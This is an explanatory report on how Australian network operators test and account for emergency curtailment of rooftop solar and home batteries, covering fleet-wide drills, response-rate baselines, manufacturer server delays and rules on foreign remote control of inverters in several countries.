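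Under South Australia's newer scheme, the capability test runs while the installer is still at the house and can fix a fault without a second visit. The older scheme, which relies on relevant agents, had no such test, so nobody knows how many of its systems were installed correctly.

Victoria had three or four difficult months at the start. Its network companies then provided trained support staff for installers and reported their progress every week, and a state reference group brought them together with installers and manufacturers. The companies also learned from SA Power Networks. The energy regulator approved A$43.45 million of spending on the Victorian scheme, so raising compliance this way was not cheap. Victoria appears to have improved faster than South Australia, but it is hard to be sure because the two states' figures use different denominators.

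The traffic-light system may become less effective. SA Power Networks says the system depends partly on federal certificates that subsidise small solar systems, and these will eventually end. Other states would need to give network operators a penalty or payment that lasts longer.

### New South Wales begins testing

New South Wales is introducing its backstop with version 1.2 of CSIP-AUS. Under the previous version, manufacturers sometimes had to repeat their tests for each network operator's server because the servers differed. Version 1.2 has a larger common set of tests that should cover every operator's server, but Jones reported in October 2025 that most existing software needed work to comply. ANU's *Milestone moment* (17 February 2026) reported that the inverter company Solinteg was the first manufacturer to complete certification.

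New South Wales had planned to start in mid-2026. In May, the state government postponed the start until late in the year and put the 30 June equipment deadline under review (NSW Government, *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism CER Installer Portal Project Update 2*, 2026). By 1 October, the national body that issues security certificates had stopped accepting certification to the old version.

The rollout began on 23 November 2026, when installers had to start using a single state portal for all three network companies. Essential Energy introduced backstop requirements in its first postcodes the same day and expects to cover its whole network by early February. According to Ausgrid's *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism*, capability tests start on 30 November in its network, which covers much of Sydney, and all new and upgraded systems must comply from 22 February 2027. It is too early to judge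 the pass rate.

The portal may make the capability test harder to skip, because installers must also use it to file the electrical compliance certificate for a new solar system. But the portal creates a job only after the network company approves a connection application, so a system installed without an application could still go undetected.

If a site has no reliable internet or fails the test, the installer must cap its exports at 1.5 kW. The NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* lets installers run the test through a mobile hotspot, but the same cap applies until the home has a permanent connection. South Australia's early compliance rate was 40 per cent, so the network companies will probably need to check these caps rather than trust the installer's word.

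The same guidance says that installing a battery doesn't trigger the backstop requirements, so someone who adds one to an older solar system might never have a capability test.

### Sites that stop working later

A site can pass its test and stop responding a month later. The household may change internet providers and forget to give the inverter the new Wi-Fi password. The manufacturer may update the device's firmware or change the software on its own server. An electrician may add a battery or a second inverter that the original software doesn't control. AEMO lists such changes among the likely reasons correctly installed sites fail to respond.

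Even a low failure rate adds up if nobody repairs the failed sites. If 3 per cent of working sites failed each year (an invented rate), an 83 per cent pass rate would fall to about 61 per cent after ten years.

A lost internet connection is the easiest of these faults to detect. South Australian sites with flexible exports contact the server every hour, so the network operator can see which ones have stopped making contact. The fallback limit reduces the harm, but it gives the owner only a weak reason to reconnect. A home that would have exported 5 kW for four hours loses 14 kWh of exports under a 1.5 kW limit, worth 70 cents if the retailer pays 5 cents a kWh.

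Firmware faults can be harder to find, because a device may keep sending normal readings while failing to respond to commands. The best check is to repeat the capability test remotely, at a few sites with each device model after every update and at all sites perhaps once a year. IEEE 1547, the main American standard for connecting small generators to the grid, provides for new checks after firmware changes and some hardware repairs. An Australian network operator with a working test server could run the remote tests without sending anyone to the house.

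Repairs are harder to arrange. AEMO found that nobody is clearly responsible for keeping a site connected after installation, and the Smart Energy Council, an industry group, says installers can't afford repeated visits.

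## Test the whole fleet and calculate what it will deliver

A house passes its capability test when its equipment responds to one order, usually while the installer is still there. An emergency order goes to tens of thousands of houses at once, perhaps years later, and 15 to 30 per cent of correctly installed Australian sites have failed to respond to one. In an at-scale test, the network operator commands a whole fleet as it would in an emergency and measures how many megawatts the order produces.

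According to AEMO, only two Australian organisations, Synergy in Western Australia and SA Power Networks, had commanded their fleets on this scale by June 2025. The compliance rates for Victoria and Queensland show how many systems could receive an order, but nobody knew how many would act on it.

### Choose the day and the hour

AEMO recommends a full test at least once a year, shortly before the season when demand is lowest. In Australia, a test in August leaves a few weeks to repair faults before the mild, sunny days of spring.

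A clear sky makes the response easier to see, because passing cloud also cuts solar output. But AEMO prefers an hour when the panels are only moderately productive, because a drill removes generation from the grid. If 100,000 homes each lose 1.5 kW, other power stations have to supply the missing 150 MW, then reduce their output when the panels return. The drill should also end while the sun is still high enough to show which panels haven't come back on.

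The test can miss a working system if there is too little sun. A 5 kW system running at 20 per cent of its rating produces 1 kW. If the household uses 1 kW, it exports nothing, and a zero-export order has no visible effect. At 60 per cent, the same house exports 2 kW and the response is obvious. Homes with batteries are hardest to test in the morning, before the battery is full.

AEMO suggests a test of at least 60 to 90 minutes for orders sent over the internet. A 60-minute test can check a 60-minute target, but it can't distinguish a device that would have responded after 70 minutes from one that has no connection, and the two need different repairs. Neither a 60-minute nor a 90-minute test shows whether a fleet can hold its response for the four hours in the earlier 200 MW requirement. A network operator could check that separately on a few hundred randomly chosen homes.

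The control rooms also need to agree who can pause a drill. SA Power Networks' *Annual Smarter Homes Solar Curtailment Test* lists 19 August as the scheduled date of the 2025 drill. Around noon that day, a forecasting company's faulty update pushed up the frequency of the whole eastern grid. Nothing suggests the two were connected, but the grid had too much power at that moment, and releasing a large block of curtailed panels would have added to the surplus.

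### How much warning to give

A surprise test gives a more realistic result, because manufacturers can't assign extra staff or restart their servers the night before. SA Power Networks' *Testing our capacity to respond to a system security emergency* describes a drill, apparently the one in August 2024, that the company prepared weeks ahead using weather forecasts. But it told installers only on the morning of the test, and put a notice on its website for customers.

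The cost to each household was small. The average customer lost 1.5 kWh of solar generation, worth 9 cents as exports or 83 cents if the household would otherwise have used it. For 100,000 homes, the total is between A$9,000 and A$83,000.

AEMO is wary of rules requiring advance notice to every customer, because a date fixed in advance could turn out to be cloudy. But some network companies find that warning installers helps them deal with worried callers. Announcing a window of several weeks, without naming the day, would probably satisfy most people. Households should also hear afterwards if their panels failed to restart.

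### Measure against what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe what the fleet would have done without the order, so the network operator needs a baseline to calculate the delivered response.

Comparing exports before and during the drill is the simplest method, but cloud can distort it. A better one is to leave some homes out at random. Suppose a network operator has 100,000 homes, holds back 5,000 and commands the other 95,000. Before the drill, the average home exports 2.0 kW. During it, thin cloud arrives, the held-back homes export 1.8 kW and the commanded ones export 0.9 kW:

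delivered response = (1.8 − 0.9) × 95,000 = 85.5 MW

The before-and-after method would give (2.0 − 0.9) kW × 95,000, or 104.5 MW, which overstates the fleet's reduction by 19 MW because cloud caused that part of the drop. The held-back group is large enough to give a reliable estimate. If exports vary between homes with a standard deviation of 1.5 kW, the sampling error in the total is about 2 MW.

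In a real emergency, the network operator will want every home to take part, so it must estimate the baseline from a model of sunshine and household use. It can check the model during drills by comparing its estimates with data from a held-back group of homes.

Meter data limits what a test can show. AEMO has five-minute readings for many South Australian homes. To analyse a test there, it mainly needs a list of the homes in the scheme, with each system's size, number of phases and any export limit. Western Australia relies on 30-minute readings, which can show that a system switched off but not that it did so within 15 minutes. AEMO doesn't have access to those household readings, so it couldn't verify Synergy's results as it did South Australia's.

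Readings also contain errors. AEMO counted a South Australian site as curtailed if, within 50 minutes, its exports fell below 0.48 kW per phase, which includes a 0.4 kW allowance for metering. Results from two drills are comparable only if both used the same threshold and time limit.

### Set the pass mark before the drill

A fleet that must deliver 200 MW on a bright spring day can't deliver that much on a moderate day in August, so the pass mark should depend on the control room's forecast for the test hour. If the forecast is 110 MW and the requirement allows a 10 per cent shortfall, the fleet passes at 99 MW. This tests both the devices and the forecast, which the operator will depend on.

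Each manufacturer also needs its own pass mark, because a fleet can respond well overall even when one company's systems do not. In South Australia's older scheme, some companies' systems responded at rates of 80 to 90 per cent and others at only 10 to 30 per cent, with similar results from one event to the next. If a company with a rate of 85 per cent has nine-tenths of a fleet and one with a rate of 20 per cent has the rest, the overall rate is still 78.5 per cent. The second company's low rate matters more if most of its customers are in one suburb or if it is growing quickly.

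A failed test should immediately reduce the megawatts shown on the operator's display. If a manufacturer's platform has a serious fault, Synergy removes that manufacturer's whole fleet from the expected response. Once the fault is fixed, Synergy usually runs two or three small tests before restoring the fleet.

### Drills in Western Australia

Western Australia has the most regular testing programme. Since February 2022, new systems there of up to 5 kVA have had to accept remote control if they earn export payments. Synergy tests remote control of the full fleet for two to three hours twice a year, in February or March and again in August. Western Power and AEMO take part, so control-room staff also practise passing on the order.

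Between drills, Synergy runs a one-hour platform test every month with selected manufacturers. It also tests each new manufacturer before adding it to the fleet, and runs small tests after major software changes. This means it can find faults without waiting for the next drill.

In the drill of 13 March 2025, systems with a combined rating of 208 MW responded, which was 67 per cent of the controllable fleet. Synergy normally expects about 75 per cent. It reported a problem with the systems it controls through smart meters, but these make up less than 3 per cent of its capability. Even if all of them had failed, that would account for only about three percentage points of the eight-point shortfall.

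The 208 MW is rated capacity. If those panels were running at 75 per cent, switching them off would remove 156 MW. Synergy's estimate of a 247 MW response in the platform test of 20 May 2025 is probably also a total of rated capacity, because it is higher than the March drill's figure even though the test covered only selected manufacturers and began at nine on a late-autumn morning, when panels produce little.

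### South Australia's drill of 22 August 2024

SA Power Networks tested about 400 MW of panels in four blocks of 100 MW, each for an hour. Three blocks ran in the morning and one in the afternoon. The sun was weak, and the panels produced 12 per cent of their rated output during the first block and 43 per cent during the last.

The drill covered about 58,000 sites in the older scheme, which relies on relevant agents. Of these, 39,899 were exporting enough for AEMO to judge their response, and 49.3 per cent of them curtailed. The drill was held on a dim morning, which saved customers money but left the other 18,503 sites, about a third of the fleet, exporting too little to test. The rate across all the sites would be 65 per cent if all the untested ones would have responded on a sunnier day, and 34 per cent if none would have.

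The newer scheme, which uses CSIP-AUS, did better. Among 2,335 sites that had passed a capability test and were exporting, 76 per cent curtailed, 12 per cent had lost contact and correctly applied their fallback limit, and 12 per cent showed no clear response. Another 449 sites weren't exporting, which AEMO thinks was partly because their batteries were charging.

AEMO then estimated that the older scheme would deliver about 41 MW within 50 minutes and the newer one 6.7 MW if panels were generating at 65 per cent of their rating, as they were on the day of a real order in February 2024. The older scheme's panels would be generating roughly 244 MW at that level, so 41 MW is 17 per cent of their output, even though 49 per cent of sites responded.

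Part of the gap probably comes from the scaling. AEMO increased the measured response in proportion to solar output, but exports rise faster than output. A house that uses 1 kW and has a 5 kW solar system exports 0.1 kW when the panels run at 22 per cent of capacity and 2.25 kW at 65 per cent, so the exports available to cut grow more than twentyfold while output triples. The estimate is therefore likely to be too low for systems that stop only their exports. An operator who needs a dependable number for a bright spring day has to test at least a sample of homes in similar sunshine.

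The day after what appears to be this drill, SA Power Networks announced that the test had proved the agents' response and that it could "confidently rely" on the measure. AEMO's meter analysis later found no clear response at half the older sites it could judge. The response rate had improved from AEMO's November 2022 estimate of 30 to 40 per cent, but it was hardly high enough to justify that confidence. A network operator should wait for the meter data before announcing a result.

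SA Power Networks planned a larger drill for August 2025, with about 100,000 customers, and PV Tech's *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia* describes another of the same size on 25 August 2026. The 2026 drill was meant to check that systems switched off, agents acted quickly and everything reconnected. Both announcements came before the tests, so they give no response rates. The 2024 drill appears to be the latest in South Australia with detailed public results.

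A test of 100,000 systems may not control them all at once. SA Power Networks' *Have you noticed a short disruption to your solar today?* describes one such test, which ran in stages from 8 am until sunset and lasted no more than an hour for each customer. Staging protects the grid, but it also spreads the servers' work across the day. A server that handles 15,000 commands an hour might still fail if it receives 100,000 at once.

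The network operator could test the servers separately, without losing any solar power, by sending every device an export limit equal to the one already in force. All the platforms would have to pass on the message, and all the devices would have to acknowledge it. The operator could then curtail real output in blocks.

### Did the panels come back?

Within a week of the August 2024 drill, every curtailed site in the newer scheme and 99.71 per cent of those in the older scheme were exporting normally. Of the 26 sites in the older scheme that took more than a month, 11 returned within three months and nine more within six and a half. The last six were still not exporting in May 2025, nine months after the drill.

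Manufacturers can often fix a missed reconnection signal remotely, but a broken inverter needs a visit. The drill may not have caused all 26 cases. If 1 per cent of inverters broke down each year (an invented rate), a fleet of 20,000 would have about 17 breakdowns in an ordinary month.

Operators can also use the homes held back for the baseline to estimate how many failures the drill caused. If 0.1 per cent of the held-back homes stop exporting in the following month, and 0.2 per cent of the curtailed homes do, the drill probably caused about half the failures among the curtailed homes. Customers whose panels stop working deserve help whatever the cause, but the comparison shows whether the control system needs repair.

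### From 100 MW of solar to 43 MW

To predict what a fleet will deliver, AEMO starts with all the solar power being generated by systems that are supposed to have a backstop, then removes the part lost at each step. In its worked example, 133 MW of panels run at 75 per cent and generate 100 MW:

| Step | Assumption | MW remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Generating under the scheme | 75% of rated capacity | 100 |
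| Registered with the network operator | 92.5% | 93 |
| Under active control, not a fixed limit | 85% | 79 |
| Set up correctly | 80% | 63 |
| Responds to the order | 75% | 47 |
| Exports removed, after household use | 10% of generation used at home | 43 |

AEMO then adds power that other homes keep off the grid. About a tenth of the correctly installed systems have lost contact and apply their fallback limit, which avoids 6 MW. Homes with fixed limits avoid another 10 MW, assuming that 80 per cent of them comply. If the order can also stop households from using their own solar power, it adds 5 MW:

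(43 + 6 + 10) ÷ 100 = 59%, or 64% with the extra 5 MW

Failed setup causes the largest loss, nearly 16 MW. Systems that were set up correctly but do nothing account for about 9 MW, and unregistered systems for 7 or 8 MW.

The example overstates what fallback and fixed limits would deliver because it sets both at zero, whereas South Australia's are 1.5 kW per phase. A single-phase home with a 5 kW system at 75 per cent output would export about 3.4 kW without a limit, so a 1.5 kW limit cuts its exports by only 1.9 kW. At that rate, the 16 MW from these homes would fall to about 9 MW, and the 59 per cent would fall to 52 per cent.

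Suppose the scheme does deliver 60 per cent. The earlier shortfall of 200 MW then seems to need:

200 ÷ 0.60 = 333 MW generating under the scheme

At 75 per cent output, that means about 444 MW of panels. But this calculation overstates what the operator can order. Fixed limits apply all day, so the operational demand on the control-room screen already includes their effect. The same is true of homes that lost contact earlier and have already fallen back. The order itself produces only the 43 MW:

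200 ÷ 0.43 = 465 MW generating under the scheme

That takes about 620 MW of panels. If only 333 MW were generating in the region, the order would raise demand by 143 MW and leave the operator 57 MW short. AEMO's measure helps judge how well a scheme limits solar exports overall, but someone deciding whether an order will be enough needs the smaller figure.

Calculating the rate from registered capacity alone can make the same fleet look much better. Of the 93 MW that registered, 63 MW, or 68 per cent, is set up correctly. If an operator applied that rate to 300 MW of generation, the expected response would be 204 MW, which would appear to be enough, but the order would deliver only 129 MW. The 68 per cent figure accurately describes readiness among registered systems, but it does not account for systems that never registered or don't respond.

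Reported response rates for the storm of November 2022 varied widely with what was counted. The agents reported that between 49 and 82 per cent of correctly installed systems responded, depending on the day. AEMO's figure of 30 to 40 per cent covers the whole fleet, including improperly set up systems, and probably counts some that switched off because the voltage was high. Anyone publishing a response rate should give its numerator, denominator and time limit, and say whether it counts homes, rated capacity or actual generation.

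### The real order of 15 February 2024

SA Power Networks used its newer scheme in earnest on 15 February 2024, two days after major transmission lines tripped in neighbouring Victoria. Homes in areas that offered flexible exports were generating about 11.1 MW. The order lasted 100 minutes, and AEMO traced where the power went:

| What happened to the generation | MW |
|---|---|
| Homes cut their exports to about zero | 4.1 |
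| Homes that had lost contact applied their fallback limit | 0.8 |
| Households used their own solar power | 2.2 |
| Systems had not passed a capability test | 2.0 |
| Homes exported more than their fixed limit allowed | 1.0 |
| Systems had passed the test but did not respond | 0.8 |
| Homes exported within their fixed limit | 0.1 |

The first two rows make up the 4.9 MW that AEMO counts as delivered, or 44 per cent. The other rows should add up to 6.2 MW but come to 6.1 MW because of rounding.

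The order was for zero export, so households could still use their own generation and comply. A zero-generation order would have captured most of the 2.2 MW, but by mid-2025 nobody had tested that command at scale through CSIP-AUS.

Most of the remaining loss came from problems that should have been fixed before the emergency. Failed or missing capability tests and breached fixed limits accounted for 3.0 MW, nearly four times the loss from properly installed systems that did not respond to the order. SA Power Networks has since raised compliance with both the tests and the limits, so the same order should now deliver more.

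Counting sites instead of megawatts gives a much higher success rate. Of the 889 sites that had passed their tests and were exporting, 661 curtailed and 104 fell back correctly, a success rate of 86 per cent. That figure is accurate for those 889 sites, but an operator who applied it to 11.1 MW would have expected 9.5 MW, more than was delivered.

The event was small and the scheme was only seven months old, but the event is still strong evidence about where losses occur, because AEMO checked each site's meter and nobody had prepared the fleet for a test.

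### Batteries in California, larger plants in Germany

In a California test on 29 July 2025, about 100,000 home batteries discharged together from 7 pm to 9 pm. Most were in a state-funded reserve programme called Demand Side Grid Support. The Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, calculated that the batteries delivered 535 MW on average, or about 1,070 MWh over the two hours. Sunrun and Tesla, which managed most of the batteries, commissioned the analysis.

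Their interest in a good result doesn't make the number wrong, and batteries measure their own output well. It is harder to tell how much of that output was additional, because many Californian tariffs are highest between 4 pm and 9 pm and some of the batteries would have been discharging anyway. If the average battery would have supplied 1 kW without the event, the increase was 435 MW. An operator planning for a shortage needs that smaller figure, because the forecast of evening demand already accounts for the usual discharge.

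The test was also easier for the fleet than an Australian backstop drill, because companies knew the time beforehand and could charge the batteries, and their customers had volunteered and expected payment. It therefore provides little evidence of how the fleet would respond to an unexpected order with a 15-minute deadline. It did match the way the batteries are used during heatwaves, and Californian home batteries supplied 580 MW on a hot evening in September 2026, which suggests the test result wasn't a fluke.

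Since February 2025, German law has required network operators to check every year that they can control the generating plants on their networks. In this *Steuerbarkeitscheck* (controllability check), the operator orders a plant to reduce its output and confirms that the measured feed-in falls. The check mainly concerns plants above 100 kW, which have had to be remotely controllable for years, while most home systems still lack a smart-meter gateway and control box.

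This makes the German check closer to an audit of South Australia's SCADA sites than to a drill with 100,000 homes. It is good at finding a plant with a dead receiver or a wrong setting. But network operators can test plants separately, so successful tests don't show that a thousand plants would respond to one order at noon on a holiday, when several control rooms are busy and one communications company is carrying all the signals. Australia's drills come closer to testing that, though they cover far less generating capacity.

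### Storms and orders to several regions

Network operators choose calm, clear days for drills, but emergencies often follow storms. In November 2022, AEMO postponed transmission line maintenance, brought extra load into service and curtailed large power plants before it turned to rooftop solar. pv magazine Australia's *Rooftop solar returns as SA rebuilds after wild storms* (2022) reports that SA Power Networks then asked the public at 2 pm on 13 November to switch off their solar systems. Some households may have done so by hand, which makes it even harder to tell how well the automatic orders worked.

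Another such storm hit South Australia on 19 November 2026. It brought down two transmission towers on the Eyre Peninsula and cut power to about 30,000 properties, according to Xinhua's *Major blackout hits South Australia after storm* (2026). An emergency alert warned residents that their phones might not work, and the authorities prioritised restoring power to telecommunications towers. *South Australia cuts rooftop solar after storm sparks power outages* (2026) reported the next day that the state had also cut rooftop solar. Unlike an August drill, meter data from homes that still had power could show how the larger fleet performs in a storm.

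Homes that have lost their internet connection but not their power are a bigger difficulty than homes in a power cut, because they can keep exporting until their fallback limits take effect. In a power cut, a home's panels normally shut down and export nothing.

A drill can reproduce part of this. The network operator could disconnect a random sample of devices from its server and check that they move to their fallback limits. It could also declare the internet route unavailable halfway through an exercise and have its staff prepare to raise the voltage instead. Neither test would reproduce flooded telephone exchanges or control room staff who have been dealing with fallen lines since the previous night.

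Separate drills in each state also miss the effect of a shared server. Suppose a manufacturer's platform can command 1,000 devices a minute. It reaches 50,000 devices in South Australia in 50 minutes and passes a 60-minute test. If Victoria orders another 100,000 devices to curtail at the same time, the platform needs 150 minutes to reach them all and has reached only 40 per cent after an hour.

AEMO says demand could fall dangerously low in all mainland regions of the eastern grid at once. It recommends joint drills for Victoria and South Australia first, then Queensland and New South Wales. A joint drill takes more generation off the grid than a single-region drill and needs many companies to cooperate. In mid-2025, Australia had no formal rules requiring one. Until the states hold a joint drill, an operator who needs several regions to respond together should count on less than the sum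 of their separate test results.

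## Hold manufacturers and aggregators to their performance

If a drill shows that one manufacturer's devices responded two hours late, nobody on Australia's eastern grid has clear power to make the manufacturer fix its server. The legal duty rests mainly with the network companies, but the last step in controlling the devices often depends on computers that these companies do not own and cannot inspect.

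### Responsible for someone else's server

The New South Wales government has promised, in its reply to a consultation, to make the network companies' duty more explicit by writing backstop obligations into their licences (NSW DCCEEW, *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism and CER Installer Portal*, 2025). Manufacturers based overseas do not hold such licences, so they do not risk losing one.

South Australia's relevant agents have 15 minutes to activate a disconnection, but an agent who does so after ten minutes appears to meet the limit even if the devices take three hours to respond.

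Delays of that length have occurred. In the state's older scheme, AEMO identified four slow manufacturers: 40 to 55 per cent of their devices took one to three hours to respond and another 10 to 15 per cent possibly took more than six, so about half to 70 per cent probably missed the 60-minute target. If such a fleet were exporting 100 MW at noon, the operator could count on a reduction of at most 30 to 50 MW by one o'clock. Some of the remaining devices might not respond until after 6 pm, when the panels would be producing little or nothing.

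AEMO and the network companies were still investigating the causes in 2025, but a simple queue could produce delays of this length. Suppose a platform has 60,000 devices and can send 500 commands a minute. It needs two hours to reach them all. If a quarter of all attempts fail and the server tries again each time, the total number of attempts is:

60,000 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 80,000

That takes 160 minutes. Ten times the server capacity would cut it to 16 minutes, but most of that capacity would be used only a few hours a year.

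The manufacturer isn't always at fault. According to AEMO, every Australian organisation that uses the internet route has had trouble with overloaded servers, and some of the failures were large outages of servers belonging to the network companies or their suppliers. To find out who caused a delay, a network operator needs three timestamps for each order: when its server sent the order, when the manufacturer's platform accepted it and when the device changed its output. Without the second, the operator can't tell whether the delay occurred before or after the platform accepted the order.

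### Who pays for a faster server

Manufacturers told AEMO that it was unclear who should pay to fix the delays. Spare servers, backup systems and realistic load tests are expensive and need specialists, and a manufacturer gains little by paying for them. Some also blamed the network companies for interpreting the same standard differently, which forced manufacturers to build and maintain several versions of one connection. Many manufacturers have headquarters overseas, and their Australian staff found it hard to ask for a larger budget when the requirements differed between networks.

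The complaint about inconsistent rules was reasonable, and governments have acted on it. In the New South Wales consultation, manufacturers asked for a single compliance test. The network companies opposed being required to run the same server but accepted that they could use the same tests. NSW DCCEEW adopted that compromise and said it would stop the network companies from adding tests beyond those in other states.

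The dispute over who pays is harder to settle, because a manufacturer earns most of its revenue when it sells the device but has to run the server for years afterwards. Suppose better servers cost A$3 million a year for 300,000 devices, which is A$10 a device each year, or A$100 over ten years. If the manufacturer adds the A$100 to the purchase price, solar and battery owners pay, but the company may have spent the money or closed by year seven. If the network operator pays the manufacturer A$10 a device each year, it can withhold payment after a failed drill, but customers without solar share the cost.

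A mixture of requirements and payments is probably best. A basic standard, such as responding within 60 minutes, should be a condition of selling the device, since the public shouldn't pay a company to make its product work. The network operator could then pay for something better, such as a 15-minute response, if this costs less than the large battery it would otherwise need.

Installers object that they become responsible for faults they can't repair. They can correct a wrong setting, for example, but can't speed up a server overseas. In New South Wales, installers, manufacturers and network companies warned that starting in spring 2025 would leave too little time for training and testing. The government postponed the start and promised to educate installers first and increase enforcement gradually. That seems fair for wiring and registration, but the installer's duty should end once the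 site has passed its test.

### The gaps AEMO listed in 2025

AEMO described several gaps in how the eastern grid governed these platforms:

- No formal process set or managed the performance of manufacturers' platforms.
- Nobody had a clear job of checking that the platforms met suitable cybersecurity standards.
- Nobody formally assessed the risk from devices that foreign companies own and operate.
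- Nothing ensured that a platform would keep working if its owner left the market, stopped supporting it or lost the credentials that devices need to connect.

A change to firmware, the software inside the device, could also remove its ability to obey an order.

The clearest progress since then has been on consistent testing, through the national certification service and the newer version of CSIP-AUS. According to Master Electricians Australia, an electrical contractors' association, energy ministers have also endorsed a national technical framework that will make accreditation compulsory for devices and installers. But the first requirements for devices to work together remain voluntary until a national regulator exists, and ministers have proposed giving that job to the existing Clean Energy Regulator. The 2026–27 federal budget provided A$97.2 million over five years to develop the national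 regulator, according to IEA's *National Technical Regulator for Consumer Energy Resources* (2026).

The Australian Energy Council's *A National Regulatory CER Framework* (2025) said the draft would tighten electricity retailers' compliance obligations but might also bring commercial opportunities.

Accreditation can keep an untested product off the market, but it doesn't ensure that a server will respond quickly five years later. The framework also aims to support "system integrity". The regulator could use that aim to set a response time for platforms, but the first gap remains open until it does.

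Cybersecurity has improved a little. Since March 2026, rules under Australia's Cyber Security Act have banned shared default passwords on most household internet-connected devices. Manufacturers also have to accept reports of security flaws and say how long they will supply updates. These rules probably cover home inverters, but they mainly concern the device, and AEMO was more worried about the platform that commands it. The gaps on foreign control and platform closure still appear mostly open.

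### What a manufacturer can change remotely

Hawaii provided an early example of how useful a manufacturer's remote access can be. Enphase makes microinverters, small inverters that each serve one solar panel. IEEE Spectrum's *In one day, 800,000 microinverters remotely retrofitted on Oahu* reports that the company and the local utility, Hawaiian Electric, reprogrammed about 800,000 of them in a day. Enphase estimated that these made up about 60 per cent of the island's distributed solar capacity and could produce up to 140 MW. The new settings kept the inverters connected through larger disturbances, making a fault less likely to switch them all off at once.

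Enphase Energy announced in 2015 that the work had saved tens of millions of dollars in possible upgrade costs. That is the company's own figure, but the saving must have been large, because electricians would otherwise have had to visit 40,000 homes, assuming 20 panels per home.

The same access would have let a bad update reach most of Oahu's distributed solar in a day. Hawaiian Electric knew about the actual update and wanted it, but network operators elsewhere may learn of an update only when devices on their networks start behaving differently. Few rules entitle them to earlier notice.

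The Deye case is less clear. In November 2024, some American owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye reported that their inverters had stopped working and displayed an error message. Sol-Ark, an American company, sells inverters that use Deye's hardware and software. Its rivals EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024) said the message mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggested a commercial dispute over who could sell Deye's products in the United States.

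Deye denied causing a shutdown. It told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown a pop-up message and that it had not controlled them remotely. The technology blog BornCity reported in *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* that Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered affected owners replacements at a reduced price. The blog also said that only Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. It first reported that the shutdown had affected Sol-Ark inverters, but later corrected this to say that it had not affected any.

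These accounts don't establish how many inverters stopped or who decided that they should. Deye's denial and the owners' reports could both be true if the firmware already contained a rule that blocked inverters sold outside their intended market, since the inverters could then have stopped without a new command. The cause makes little difference to a grid operator, because a rule the manufacturer wrote for commercial reasons could still remove generation without warning.

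### Limits on foreign control

Concern about hidden access grew in 2025, after Reuters reported that people had found undocumented communication devices in Chinese inverters. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* notes that the sources didn't name the manufacturers or say how many products were affected, so the report is weak evidence of a widespread problem. But the ordinary update channel would be enough to cause serious harm, even without hidden devices. Wood Mackenzie estimated that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, had more than half of the world inverter market in 2023.

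A Lithuanian law passed in November 2024 bars companies from countries that Lithuania considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kW. It applied to new sites from May 2025 and gave existing ones until May 2026 to comply. Owners can keep Chinese inverters but must prevent the manufacturer from controlling them remotely. This addresses the danger more directly than a hardware ban, but the size threshold leaves out homes, and 20,000 homes with 5 kW each add up to 100 MW. An owner could also nominally comply by hiring a local company that installs the manufacturer's updates without checking them.

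The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected products from any country. It also covers the manufacturer's remote software if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so it should cover many inverter platforms. Manufacturers must normally fix security flaws for at least five years, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty to report serious incidents was due to start on 11 September 2026 and most other duties on 11 December 2027. The NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large aggregators to manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers. A secure server could satisfy both laws even if it took three hours to pass on an order.

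On 28 July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-made inverters to a list of equipment it considers a security risk, according to Miller's *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots over national security* (2026). Products on the list can't get the approval that most electronics need before sale, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Models that already had approval may stay on sale, and manufacturers can apply for an exemption.

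The FCC's Covered List once named particular suppliers but now covers whole categories of product (Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the July expansion discriminatory and threatened countermeasures (Xinhua, *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products*, 2026). Less than a month later, the FCC narrowed the inverter restrictions (Casper, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*, 2026).

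Even the broad July version would have done little about the millions of inverters already on roofs. A ban based on factory location also doesn't address who runs the server. SEIA, the American solar industry association, says the country still has no common cybersecurity framework for all solar equipment.

American policy on aggregators has focused on letting them sell in electricity markets. *What Role Do Aggregators Play in Power System Security and Resilience?* (2023) describes Order 2222, a 2020 federal decision that requires wholesale markets to admit aggregators. Some states register aggregators, but no federal licence covers every company that controls home devices.

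### Britain's load control licence

Britain plans to license these companies directly. Under the energy department's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (DESNZ, August 2026), a company will need a licence if it creates a signal that controls a device such as a home battery, heat pump or car charger, or alters the signal to change its effect. A company that contracts with households for this service will need one too. Applications should open in March 2027, and the duty to hold a licence should begin in March 2028. When the government published this plan, it still had to put the regulations before Parliament. Operating without a licence would be a criminal offence, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the earlier proposal, *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*.

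An aggregator would need a licence to tell a charger to wait until midnight or to limit it to 5 kW between five and seven. A company that only sends prices would not need one, as long as the device controls its own response.

Of the 31 organisations that answered the question about this definition, 14 agreed with it and 11 disagreed. Some warned that manufacturers would face both product rules and a licence, and might remove smart features to avoid the burden. The government responded by proposing to exempt control that benefits the customer and isn't a service to network operators or electricity traders. It also excluded manufacturers that only translate a signal into a form their devices can process.

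Both exclusions reduce paperwork, but they leave out risks that have appeared elsewhere. The first might exempt a manufacturer whose cloud software charges 300,000 batteries at the cheapest hour, even though at 5 kW each they could add 1,500 MW of demand. The effect on frequency is the same whether the purpose is to lower bills or to trade. The second would exempt a server that only relays orders, the kind of server where the South Australian delays seem to have arisen.

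The licence may still apply to that server indirectly. A licensed company must have binding arrangements, such as contracts, for the important assets it uses. Ofgem, the energy regulator, could therefore hold an aggregator responsible, and the aggregator could pursue the manufacturer. This works only if the aggregator has enough bargaining power to get a useful contract.

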